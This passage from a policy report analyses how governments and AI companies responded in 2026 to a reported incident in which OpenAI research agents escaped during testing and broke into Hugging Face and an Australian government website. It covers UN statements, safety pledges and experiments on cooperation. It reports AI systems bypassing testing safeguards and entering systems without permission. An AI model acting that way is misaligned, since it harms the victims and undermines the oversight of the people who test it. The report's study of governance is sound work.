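Existing law was little help under either description. Booth explains that California and New York require large developers to disclose a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore had no duty to disclose the incident. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that legislators first passed a version that would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

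### What was already under way

Much of what governments and companies did after July had begun earlier. In the five weeks before Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's part in the break-in was not yet public on 16 July.

Fortune (2026) reports that the American government had already gone beyond proposals, restricting frontier models with few published rules in the two months before late July. Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions were the closest thing to emergency measures in the episode, but officials imposed them because of what the models could do, before anyone knew about the break-in. They also support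 Wilkinson and colleagues' point that the American government does not need a treaty to control its own companies.

Alarm about AI then grew for reasons only partly connected with the break-in. On 8 September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, The Straits Times reported. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of that above 10%. A few days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development. On 16 September António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as quoted by Asianet Newsable.

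By the time the leaders published their call, then, they had several alarming things to respond to.

### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September, is less than a page long. It opens with the benefits of AI and then refers to systems that had bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. It does not name OpenAI or Hugging Face. Three demands follow:

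1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
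3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Three are the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. South Korea and India did not sign either, so no government that had hosted one of the four AI summits signed at the launch. The call remained open to other signatories.

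Comparing it with the Bletchley Declaration shows how far the demands had moved in nearly three years:

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Call for Control, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for concern | Rapid progress, with potential for "catastrophic" harm | Recent intrusions into real systems, and warnings about the pace of development |
| Testing | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | Mandatory testing before deployment |
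| Outside scrutiny | Evaluations, without saying who should carry them out | Independent evaluation, with sufficient access |
| Openness | Developers encouraged to be transparent, as suits the context | Transparent safety protocols |
| Incidents | Not mentioned | Shared reporting of serious incidents |
| National rules | Each country writes its own, and they may differ | Common standards |
| International bodies | A network for scientific research, and existing forums | Possibly a new institution for standards and verification |
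| Poorer countries | Help with building capacity | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation |
| Next step | Another meeting in 2024 | No date |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | 20 countries and the European Commission, without either |

Incident reporting, independent access and the proposed institution are all new. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews. His comparison goes further than what the leaders signed, because that agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, while the leaders asked only for a body "able to" enable verification.

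The Bletchley text never described testing as "mandatory", but the 2026 demand is less of an advance than it looks because it is addressed to companies. Only a legislature can make testing compulsory for a company, beyond what the company requires of its own staff, and the leaders did not promise to pass such laws. In the eight EU countries that signed, the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, so the demand is a call for other countries to catch up with these eight.

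Testing before deployment would also not have prevented the break-in. The agents escaped during a test, and OpenAI said the prototype was an internal research model that it never intended to release. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy in Washington, said in July that governments could not rely solely on tests just before commercial release, and Bearman wanted rules for models that companies use internally. The call's first demand does not explicitly cover escapes during testing or models kept for internal use. This suggests that its drafters took a remedy that specialists had recommended for years and attached it to a new problem, much as Kingdon's theory predicts. The demand for shared incident reports fits the summer's events much better, although people had asked for that before too.

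Guterres welcomed the call and encouraged AI companies to work with the scientific panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, Aguirre welcomed the calls for coordination but thought the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

### Trump's speech and the Security Council

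The next day, 22 September, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to *AI leaders to brief UN*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He added that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely.

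On 23 September the Security Council met to discuss AI. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a possible loss of human control. The Council's earlier meetings on AI, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, had covered the technology more broadly.

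Four outside speakers briefed the members, and all four asked for better incident reporting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the scientific panel, wanted governments to agree on what counts as an incident. Altman called for fast, accurate reporting systems and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings. That day, in the same city, Albanese disclosed OpenAI's twelve-week delay.

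Amodei made the most detailed proposals. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, was more wary of alarm. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes him as criticising "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" and saying that the biggest risk was the unequal distribution of powerful AI. Barrot compared the state of AI to the start of the atomic age and, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

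According to the Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Delangue also told the Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. His account complicates the case for stricter safeguards, since rules that stop a model from helping an attacker can also stop it from helping the victim.

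The American representative, Michael Kratsios, repeated Trump's position. He said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted each country to build its own expertise and pass its own laws, and saw the Council's proper role as sharing good practice. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes him telling other governments that American legislators would regulate for Americans and "You should do the same for your people."

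China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported international cooperation, including better emergency response and cross-border work on AI. But in the same speech he attacked major powers that use a technological monopoly to seek "digital hegemony", a clear reference to the United States. He also wanted technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight. He said humans must always make the final decision when AI is used militarily, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026).

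Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Requiring consensus would in practice give every government a veto. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the opposite position, arguing that preventing disasters could not be left to companies. As of two days earlier, his government had still not signed the Finnish and Norwegian text.

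### What the break-in changed

World leaders would probably have made some statement on AI in September 2026 even without the break-in, given the UN calendar and the previous year's campaign for red lines. The Security Council might well have held another meeting on AI too, since it had discussed the subject in the same week of 2025 (United Nations, *10005th Meeting (PM)*).

The best evidence that the break-in had an effect is in the content of the responses, though none of the changes required a government to give anything up. The leaders based their argument on systems that had already broken out, whereas the Bletchley signatories had pointed to the speed of progress. The Council narrowed its subject from AI in general to losing control of it, and invited the head of the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. The scientific panel changed its programme to study the case.

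Kratsios had also addressed the Council in September 2025, so the American position can be compared before and after the incidents. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* quotes him as saying then that the United States "totally rejects" international attempts to govern AI. He used the same two words a year later, after American agents had broken into an American company and a friendly government's website. The incidents had no visible effect on the United States' position on a global institution, although its consent matters most.

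It is harder to tell whether a crisis prompted Albanese's support. He knew about the intrusion in Australia by the weekend before the call came out, and it may have strengthened his support. However, he had spoken in Sydney in July about the risks of AI, and his government was already planning a law on AI standards. When reporters asked whether he had timed the disclosure to help his argument at the UN, he replied that he had been establishing the facts.

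### The Chatham House conditions

Wilkinson and colleagues list the circumstances in which a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules. By their criteria, the break-in was never likely to do so.

The harm was limited and not widely shared. The known victims were American companies, other organisations that models entered during tests, and public bodies in Australia and the United States. Nobody in the Council debate described damage in China. The models were also all American, so Chinese officials could blame the whole affair on weak American regulation, and Fu's remark about technology giants suggests this view.

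OpenAI admitted responsibility within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, so the source of the attack is known, while the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. But this depended on OpenAI's honesty, because Hugging Face could see that an AI system had attacked it but could not tell whose it was. The underlying cause is still disputed, as the argument between Khlaaf and Bearman shows, and governments that disagree about the cause will disagree about the remedy.

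Experts were better organised than in most earlier cases, because the UN panel already existed and METR investigated independently. But the American government had opposed the panel's appointment, and Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He was arguing for leaving the matter to national governments, though the same point could equally support an international panel.

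International institutions existed, but none had much power to act. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them. The panel may not make recommendations, and the network of AI safety institutes leaves out China. No body was responsible for receiving a report that a company's agents had entered a foreign government's systems, which is why Australia got an email in a public mailbox. After Chernobyl, by contrast, governments could hand the problem to the IAEA.

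So the weak response is what Wilkinson and colleagues would have predicted. It doesn't confirm their main claim, because the incident met almost none of the conditions and so can't show what would happen if they were all met. It does count against the more hopeful idea that a vivid warning without much harm would bring the most powerful governments to a binding agreement.

### By December 2026

The clearest results were national. Albanese set up a taskforce that included Australia's AI Safety Institute, referred the intrusion to a parliamentary committee, and said that lessons from the intrusion would shape the planned law on AI standards. Members of the US Congress introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, and the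 department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. Such a law would have required OpenAI to report the July break-in. A related bill would require companies to be able to shut a model down in an emergency.

Days after the Council meeting, the United States and China promised a channel for AI incidents. A White House accord and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, added commitments. The Egyptian news site Elbalad reported that, in a later Council debate on technology and conflict, Fu Cong again supported the UN as the main forum for governing technology and warned against defining national security too broadly. By early December, governments had not concluded a binding agreement on frontier AI, and the call still counted as a restatement under the grades of renewal.

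It is too early to call this a failure. The Chernobyl conventions and the Financial Stability Board each took about five months, and five months after OpenAI's disclosure is 21 December 2026. But in 1986 governments ordered the drafting within weeks, whereas in their call the leaders appointed nobody to draft anything and set no deadline.

Governments will have several scheduled chances to take up the proposal in 2027. The second UN Dialogue is in May and the Geneva summit is in June, and Miliband has said that Britain will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Shared incident reporting has the best chance of adoption at these meetings because it requires the least of governments and because all four briefers at the Council wanted it, though they disagreed about much else. If governments adopt it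 there, they will be using scheduled meetings to act on an argument that came from the break-in.

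## Company safety pledges from Seoul to Washington and Paris

While governments negotiated with one another, leading developers of frontier AI signed three voluntary safety texts: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 and a call launched by France on 9 November 2026. Officials arranged the first for a scheduled summit, while the other two came after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Comparing them may show how a shock changes what companies promise.

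### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, the day before ministers at the same summit promised to work on their own thresholds. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai also joined on 7 February 2025.

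The companies' main pledge was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In it, each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies would assess their models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

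The companies chose their own thresholds, with input from governments where appropriate, and judged for themselves whether a model had crossed one. They could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking its pledges, so the only check was that outsiders could compare its published framework with what it did.

### How far they kept the promise

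The deadline worked fairly well. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted twelve companies with published policies, all among the 20 signatories of the Seoul text. The eight signatories without one were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and all three Chinese companies, including Zhipu. Some of these, such as Samsung, were arguably not building frontier models, but Mistral and Zhipu were.

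The frameworks were mostly thin. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises its oversight. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

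The criteria were stricter than the Seoul text, which never asked for a numerical limit on risk, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The lack of clear points for pausing is more damaging, because without them outsiders can hardly tell when the promise not to develop a model would apply.

In another 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues looked at companies' conduct as well as their documents. They used public evidence to score 16 companies on eight promises made to Joe Biden's administration in 2023, some of which the Seoul text repeated. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and just 17% for protecting model weights from theft. Some companies may have done more than their scores suggest, because the researchers could count only what had been disclosed,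 but secrecy is a poor excuse for companies that had also promised transparency.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing it of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. xAI had only a draft framework ready for the Paris summit and missed its own deadline for the final version, which it published that August. Four developers had earlier agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024, according to Computer Weekly, that three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access.

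The promise to stop has weakened since then. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to halt training whenever its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while others continued. Both companies explained their changes publicly, as the Seoul text required, but they retreated from its most demanding clause. Wilkinson and colleagues describe similar reasoning among governments, which do not want to accept limits that a rival might ignore.

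### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Donald Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord is national rather than international, but these companies include the developers of most leading models outside China. People use those models worldwide, so a change in how the companies test them would matter well beyond the United States. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia did so only in February 2025. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

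The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

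NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies did not agree on a common testing method. The auditors will check only whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a company with lax controls could pass its audit if it applied them faithfully.

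Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over the enterprise, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by four senior officials. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the group will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Neither task amounts to checking whether the six companies keep their promises.

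### The Paris call

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, some of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security, which the Dutch government refers to as the Paris Declaration. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report based on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six government signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also counts Japan, which is not on the Canadian list. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, along with four civil society organisations.

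Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did take part in the meeting. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), she stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. The leaders of Britain and Sierra Leone also took part, as did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but none of these three countries is on the list either.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the duties. Developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to build ways of shutting them down. They would develop a common evaluation framework with governments, drawing on the renamed network of AI safety institutes, and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. The signatories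 also promised better early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

The French presidency described the call as the first to unite companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response, though the Seoul commitments have a better claim to being first. In Paris, however, governments signed the same text as the companies and accepted duties of their own. The governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

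| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, later 20 | Trump and six companies | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups |
| Assessing risks | Repeatedly, including before release | Repeated, as monitoring during training and deployment | Repeated, with a common framework to come |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Each company sets its own | Dropped | None announced |
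| Promise not to build or release a model | Yes, if safeguards cannot contain the risk | Dropped | None announced; a way to shut models down added |
| Outside evaluation | Considered "as appropriate" | Strengthened: an independent auditor or evaluator | Strengthened: access for qualified experts |
| Company oversight | Clear roles and enough resources | Strengthened: an independent board committee | Repeated |
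| Models that break into other systems | Not mentioned | Added | Loss of control added to evaluations |
| Public reporting | Safety framework, capabilities and limits | Dropped | Repeated, with a public repository added |
| Serious incidents | Work towards sharing information | No duty to report | Early warnings and incident reports added |
| Duties on governments | None | None | Added: liability and whistleblower channels |
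| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | None | None announced |
| Enforcement | None | None | None announced |

The Washington text is stricter than the Seoul text on audits and boards, but it omits the two clauses that could have stopped a dangerous model. The companies' existing frameworks remain in place, so the omission does not cancel their 2024 promises. But the president and the developers made a fresh start without saying what level of risk would be too high.

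Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed all three texts. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris call. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, but none signed either 2026 text. This is a serious loss of coverage because the software that prompted the pledges crosses borders.

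### Why the pledges returned in 2026

The Seoul commitments and their deadline came from the summit calendar. The 2026 pledges had mixed origins. In June, before the break-in, Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring think he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks, which would make the order an effect of a capability shock. The heads of several leading companies had also asked for regulation before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to clear up confusion about the government's rules.

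The clause about hacking is the clearest effect of the summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects it with the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The incidents probably also influenced the date. The signing came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Much of the rest was older. Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them.

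The administration's dislike of binding rules did more to shape the form of the response. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that he rejected global control of AI, and on the morning of the signing he said he would not support guardrails or limit development. Opposition to new data centres had also spread among voters in both parties, and he announced that the executives would offer more money for local schools or help to reduce energy costs. A voluntary accord let him show concern about safety five weeks before the midterm elections without asking Congress for a law.

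Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills pending in Congress, includes many of the same principles as the accord, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. States had begun to require safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois required audits. The companies might have signed because they expected such rules anyway, or because they hoped to soften them. Signing is consistent with either motive, and no public record of the negotiations shows which motive they had.

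The French initiative began before the break-in too. On 17 June G7 leaders met the heads of several AI companies in Évian. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, said afterwards that there was a consensus on finding a way to align standards between democracies (Hemmadi, 2026, *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*). ABC Color describes the November meeting as a continuation of those contacts. Canada wanted something more permanent. In September, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that its prime minister, Mark Carney, a former chair of the Financial Stability Board, had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board.

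France's change of emphasis is better evidence that events mattered. Macron had hosted the 2025 summit, whose statement contained little about safety. Twenty-one months later, he promoted a text on incidents, shutdown mechanisms and loss of control. The leaders and companies were talking because of planned contacts, but the shocks of 2026, including the break-in, probably explain much of what they chose to discuss.

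### Groundwork for law, or a substitute for it?

People who welcomed the Seoul commitments often saw them as a first step. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for regulation in individual countries. Yoshua Bengio praised the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Laws are easier to write once companies have tried a practice, because legislators can see what it costs and developers cannot as easily claim that it is impossible.

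Later events partly support this view. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as the companies had promised to do in Seoul, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains a similar requirement. The Seoul pledges do not fully explain these rules, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 and California's legislators had been working on a bill before the summit. But the summit spread the practice to companies that had no framework, and lawmakers could then make an existing practice compulsory.

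The White House accord suggests that it may, "over time", make sense to write its steps into law. Its supporters already disagree about how much remains to be done. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Congress would have less left to do on Sacks's view than on Amodei's, under which the accord is a draft for legislation.

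Critics fear that a pledge reduces the pressure for law when law is possible. Kingdon's theory of policy windows explains why this could happen. After a shock, officials need to be seen to act, and a signing ceremony meets that need within weeks. Evidence about whether companies kept their word arrives much later. Stelling and colleagues published their scores 19 months after the Seoul summit, by which time the governments that had arranged the commitments were out of office. The accord with the six companies sets no deadline, so there is no date after which they would be late.

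The American record partly supports this argument. Biden obtained voluntary promises from leading companies in 2023, and Trump obtained another set from many of the same companies in 2026, with no federal law on frontier safety in between. But the 2023 promises did not stop Biden from issuing a binding executive order that October, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order after he took office in January 2025, and the companies' earlier promises had little to do with that.

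Pressure for legislation also continued for at least a few weeks after the accord. In October California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which could supply some of the standards the accord lacks. Senator Mark Warner called Trump unserious about the risks of AI, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The fate of the FRONTIER Act will be a better test. The critics will have been right if the bill's opponents cite the accord as a reason to wait, but the pledge will have helped the bill's sponsors if they use it to show that the industry can accept the duties.

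The Paris call has drawn the same complaint from outside the United States. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology lawyer at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the statement, but he said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The call does commit governments to work on liability, which would require legislation in many countries.

### Who benefits from the rules

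Some critics suspect large developers of favouring rules that they already meet. A company with thousands of staff can afford auditors, a separate control team and a board committee, but the same duties would take up a far larger share of a small competitor's budget. A law based on the accord could therefore protect the six companies that signed it. They would have more influence if they also wrote the details, and they have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The worry has some basis, since Nolan reports that smaller labs were unhappy with Washington's private rulebook. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow the pace of development.

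Defenders reply that the duties concern frontier models, which few small companies can afford to train. A legislature can also exempt smaller firms, as California did when it reserved its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The large companies do not easily meet the rules themselves. None of their frameworks scored above 35% in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, and three of the accord's six signatories had recently disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems.

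The reply is convincing about the duties, but less so about who defines them. An auditor chosen by the company, applying standards agreed by that company's largest competitors, might be stricter with newcomers than with the signatories. The Paris call partly addresses this, because its evaluations are supposed to draw on the work of government institutes and have public results. Its signatories have not yet announced when the repository will open or who will run it.

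## What would let governments act before a disaster

An example with invented figures shows how preparation could make a government more willing to sign an AI safety agreement. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, an agreement would remove 30% of the risk, and the drawbacks of signing (lost business, official effort and less freedom of action) total 15 units. The benefit of signing is the chance of disaster times the loss times the share of risk removed. At a 5% chance, that is 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.30 = 15, so the government signs if it thinks the chance is above 5%.

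Now suppose negotiators have already drafted the text and worked out how to check compliance, which halves the cost to 7.5. The government then signs if it puts the chance of disaster above 2.5%. A scare that raised its estimate from 2% to 3% would be enough. Without that preparation, a scare would have to push the estimate above 5%.

The most important omission here is what rivals do. If a major rival stays out and keeps building dangerous models, the agreement removes a smaller share of the risk, assumed in the table to be 10%.

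| Situation | Share of risk removed | Cost of signing | Government signs above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival joins, no draft | 30% | 15 | 5% |
| Rival joins, draft ready | 30% | 7.5 | 2.5% |
| Rival stays out, no draft | 10% | 15 | 15% |
| Rival stays out, draft ready | 10% | 7.5 | 7.5% |

With these numbers, the harm from the rival's absence outweighs the benefit of the draft. The downside would probably also grow, since a rival that stayed out could take the lead.

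Drafting also can't halve every kind of cost. If 13 of the 15 units are the value of the AI a country gives up, even a perfect draft saves at most 2, and the government still has to put the chance of disaster above 4.3% before it acts. Preparation should therefore help a duty to report incidents much more than it helps limits on frontier models.

Many people describe the contest over advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view with a table of payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

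The two philosophers reject this picture, arguing that racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, even for the winner, and that winning may not bring lasting dominance. Racing might make sense if the other side were certain to race, but a government can influence whether its rival does. If they are right, each country would hold back once it could trust the other to do the same, and the main task is to create that trust. But a leader who thinks the risk is small will still see a prisoner's dilemma.

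### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested in the laboratory whether fear of a common disaster is enough to make people cooperate. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play for money in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

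When the students knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, eight of the ten groups avoided it. When they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the loss and the other four had at least an 80% chance of suffering it. These groups proposed higher targets than the others but bought about half as many chips.

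*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, with 500 students, that varied how uncertain the threshold was. The middle column of the table, calculated from the rules of the game, shows how much one more chip was worth to the student who bought it if the group's total was within the uncertain range.

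| Chips needed | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups sure to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completed the total | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None |

When the threshold could fall anywhere in a range of 100 chips, buying one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, and every chip also pays each player 5 cents. The chip is therefore worth €2 to the ten players together, but a selfish player won't spend €1 to get 20 cents. With a range of ten chips, the same purchase lowers the chance by ten points, which is enough for a selfish player to buy it. In theory, the dividing line is a range of about 16 chips, and the students' behaviour changed where the theory predicted. A range of 20 chips did almost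 as much damage as a range of 100.

Later experiments tested whether a warning could help groups that started out uncertain about the threshold. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in groups of six make contributions over ten rounds. The threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, but halfway through, some groups learned that it was in a narrower range. A range of $84 to $156 made no reliable difference. A range of $108 to $132 raised contributions to about the level of groups that had known the threshold from the start. With a threshold of $120, 70% of the groups given the more precise warning would have been safe, compared with 30% of those given no warning, but there were only ten groups of each kind, so that difference could have been chance.

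*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by the same team of Hurlstone, White and Newell, tested a warning that the danger was closer than the players had thought. The experiment involved 750 people in groups of five. The warning increased contributions, but perhaps not by enough to keep groups from crossing the new threshold. The experiment also qualifies the earlier results, because uncertainty about the threshold reduced contributions only when the threshold was hard to avoid.

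Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can calculate the odds. An earlier experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that cooperation suffered most under these conditions. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the second International AI Safety Report calls the future course of AI "deeply uncertain" and warns that even developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do.

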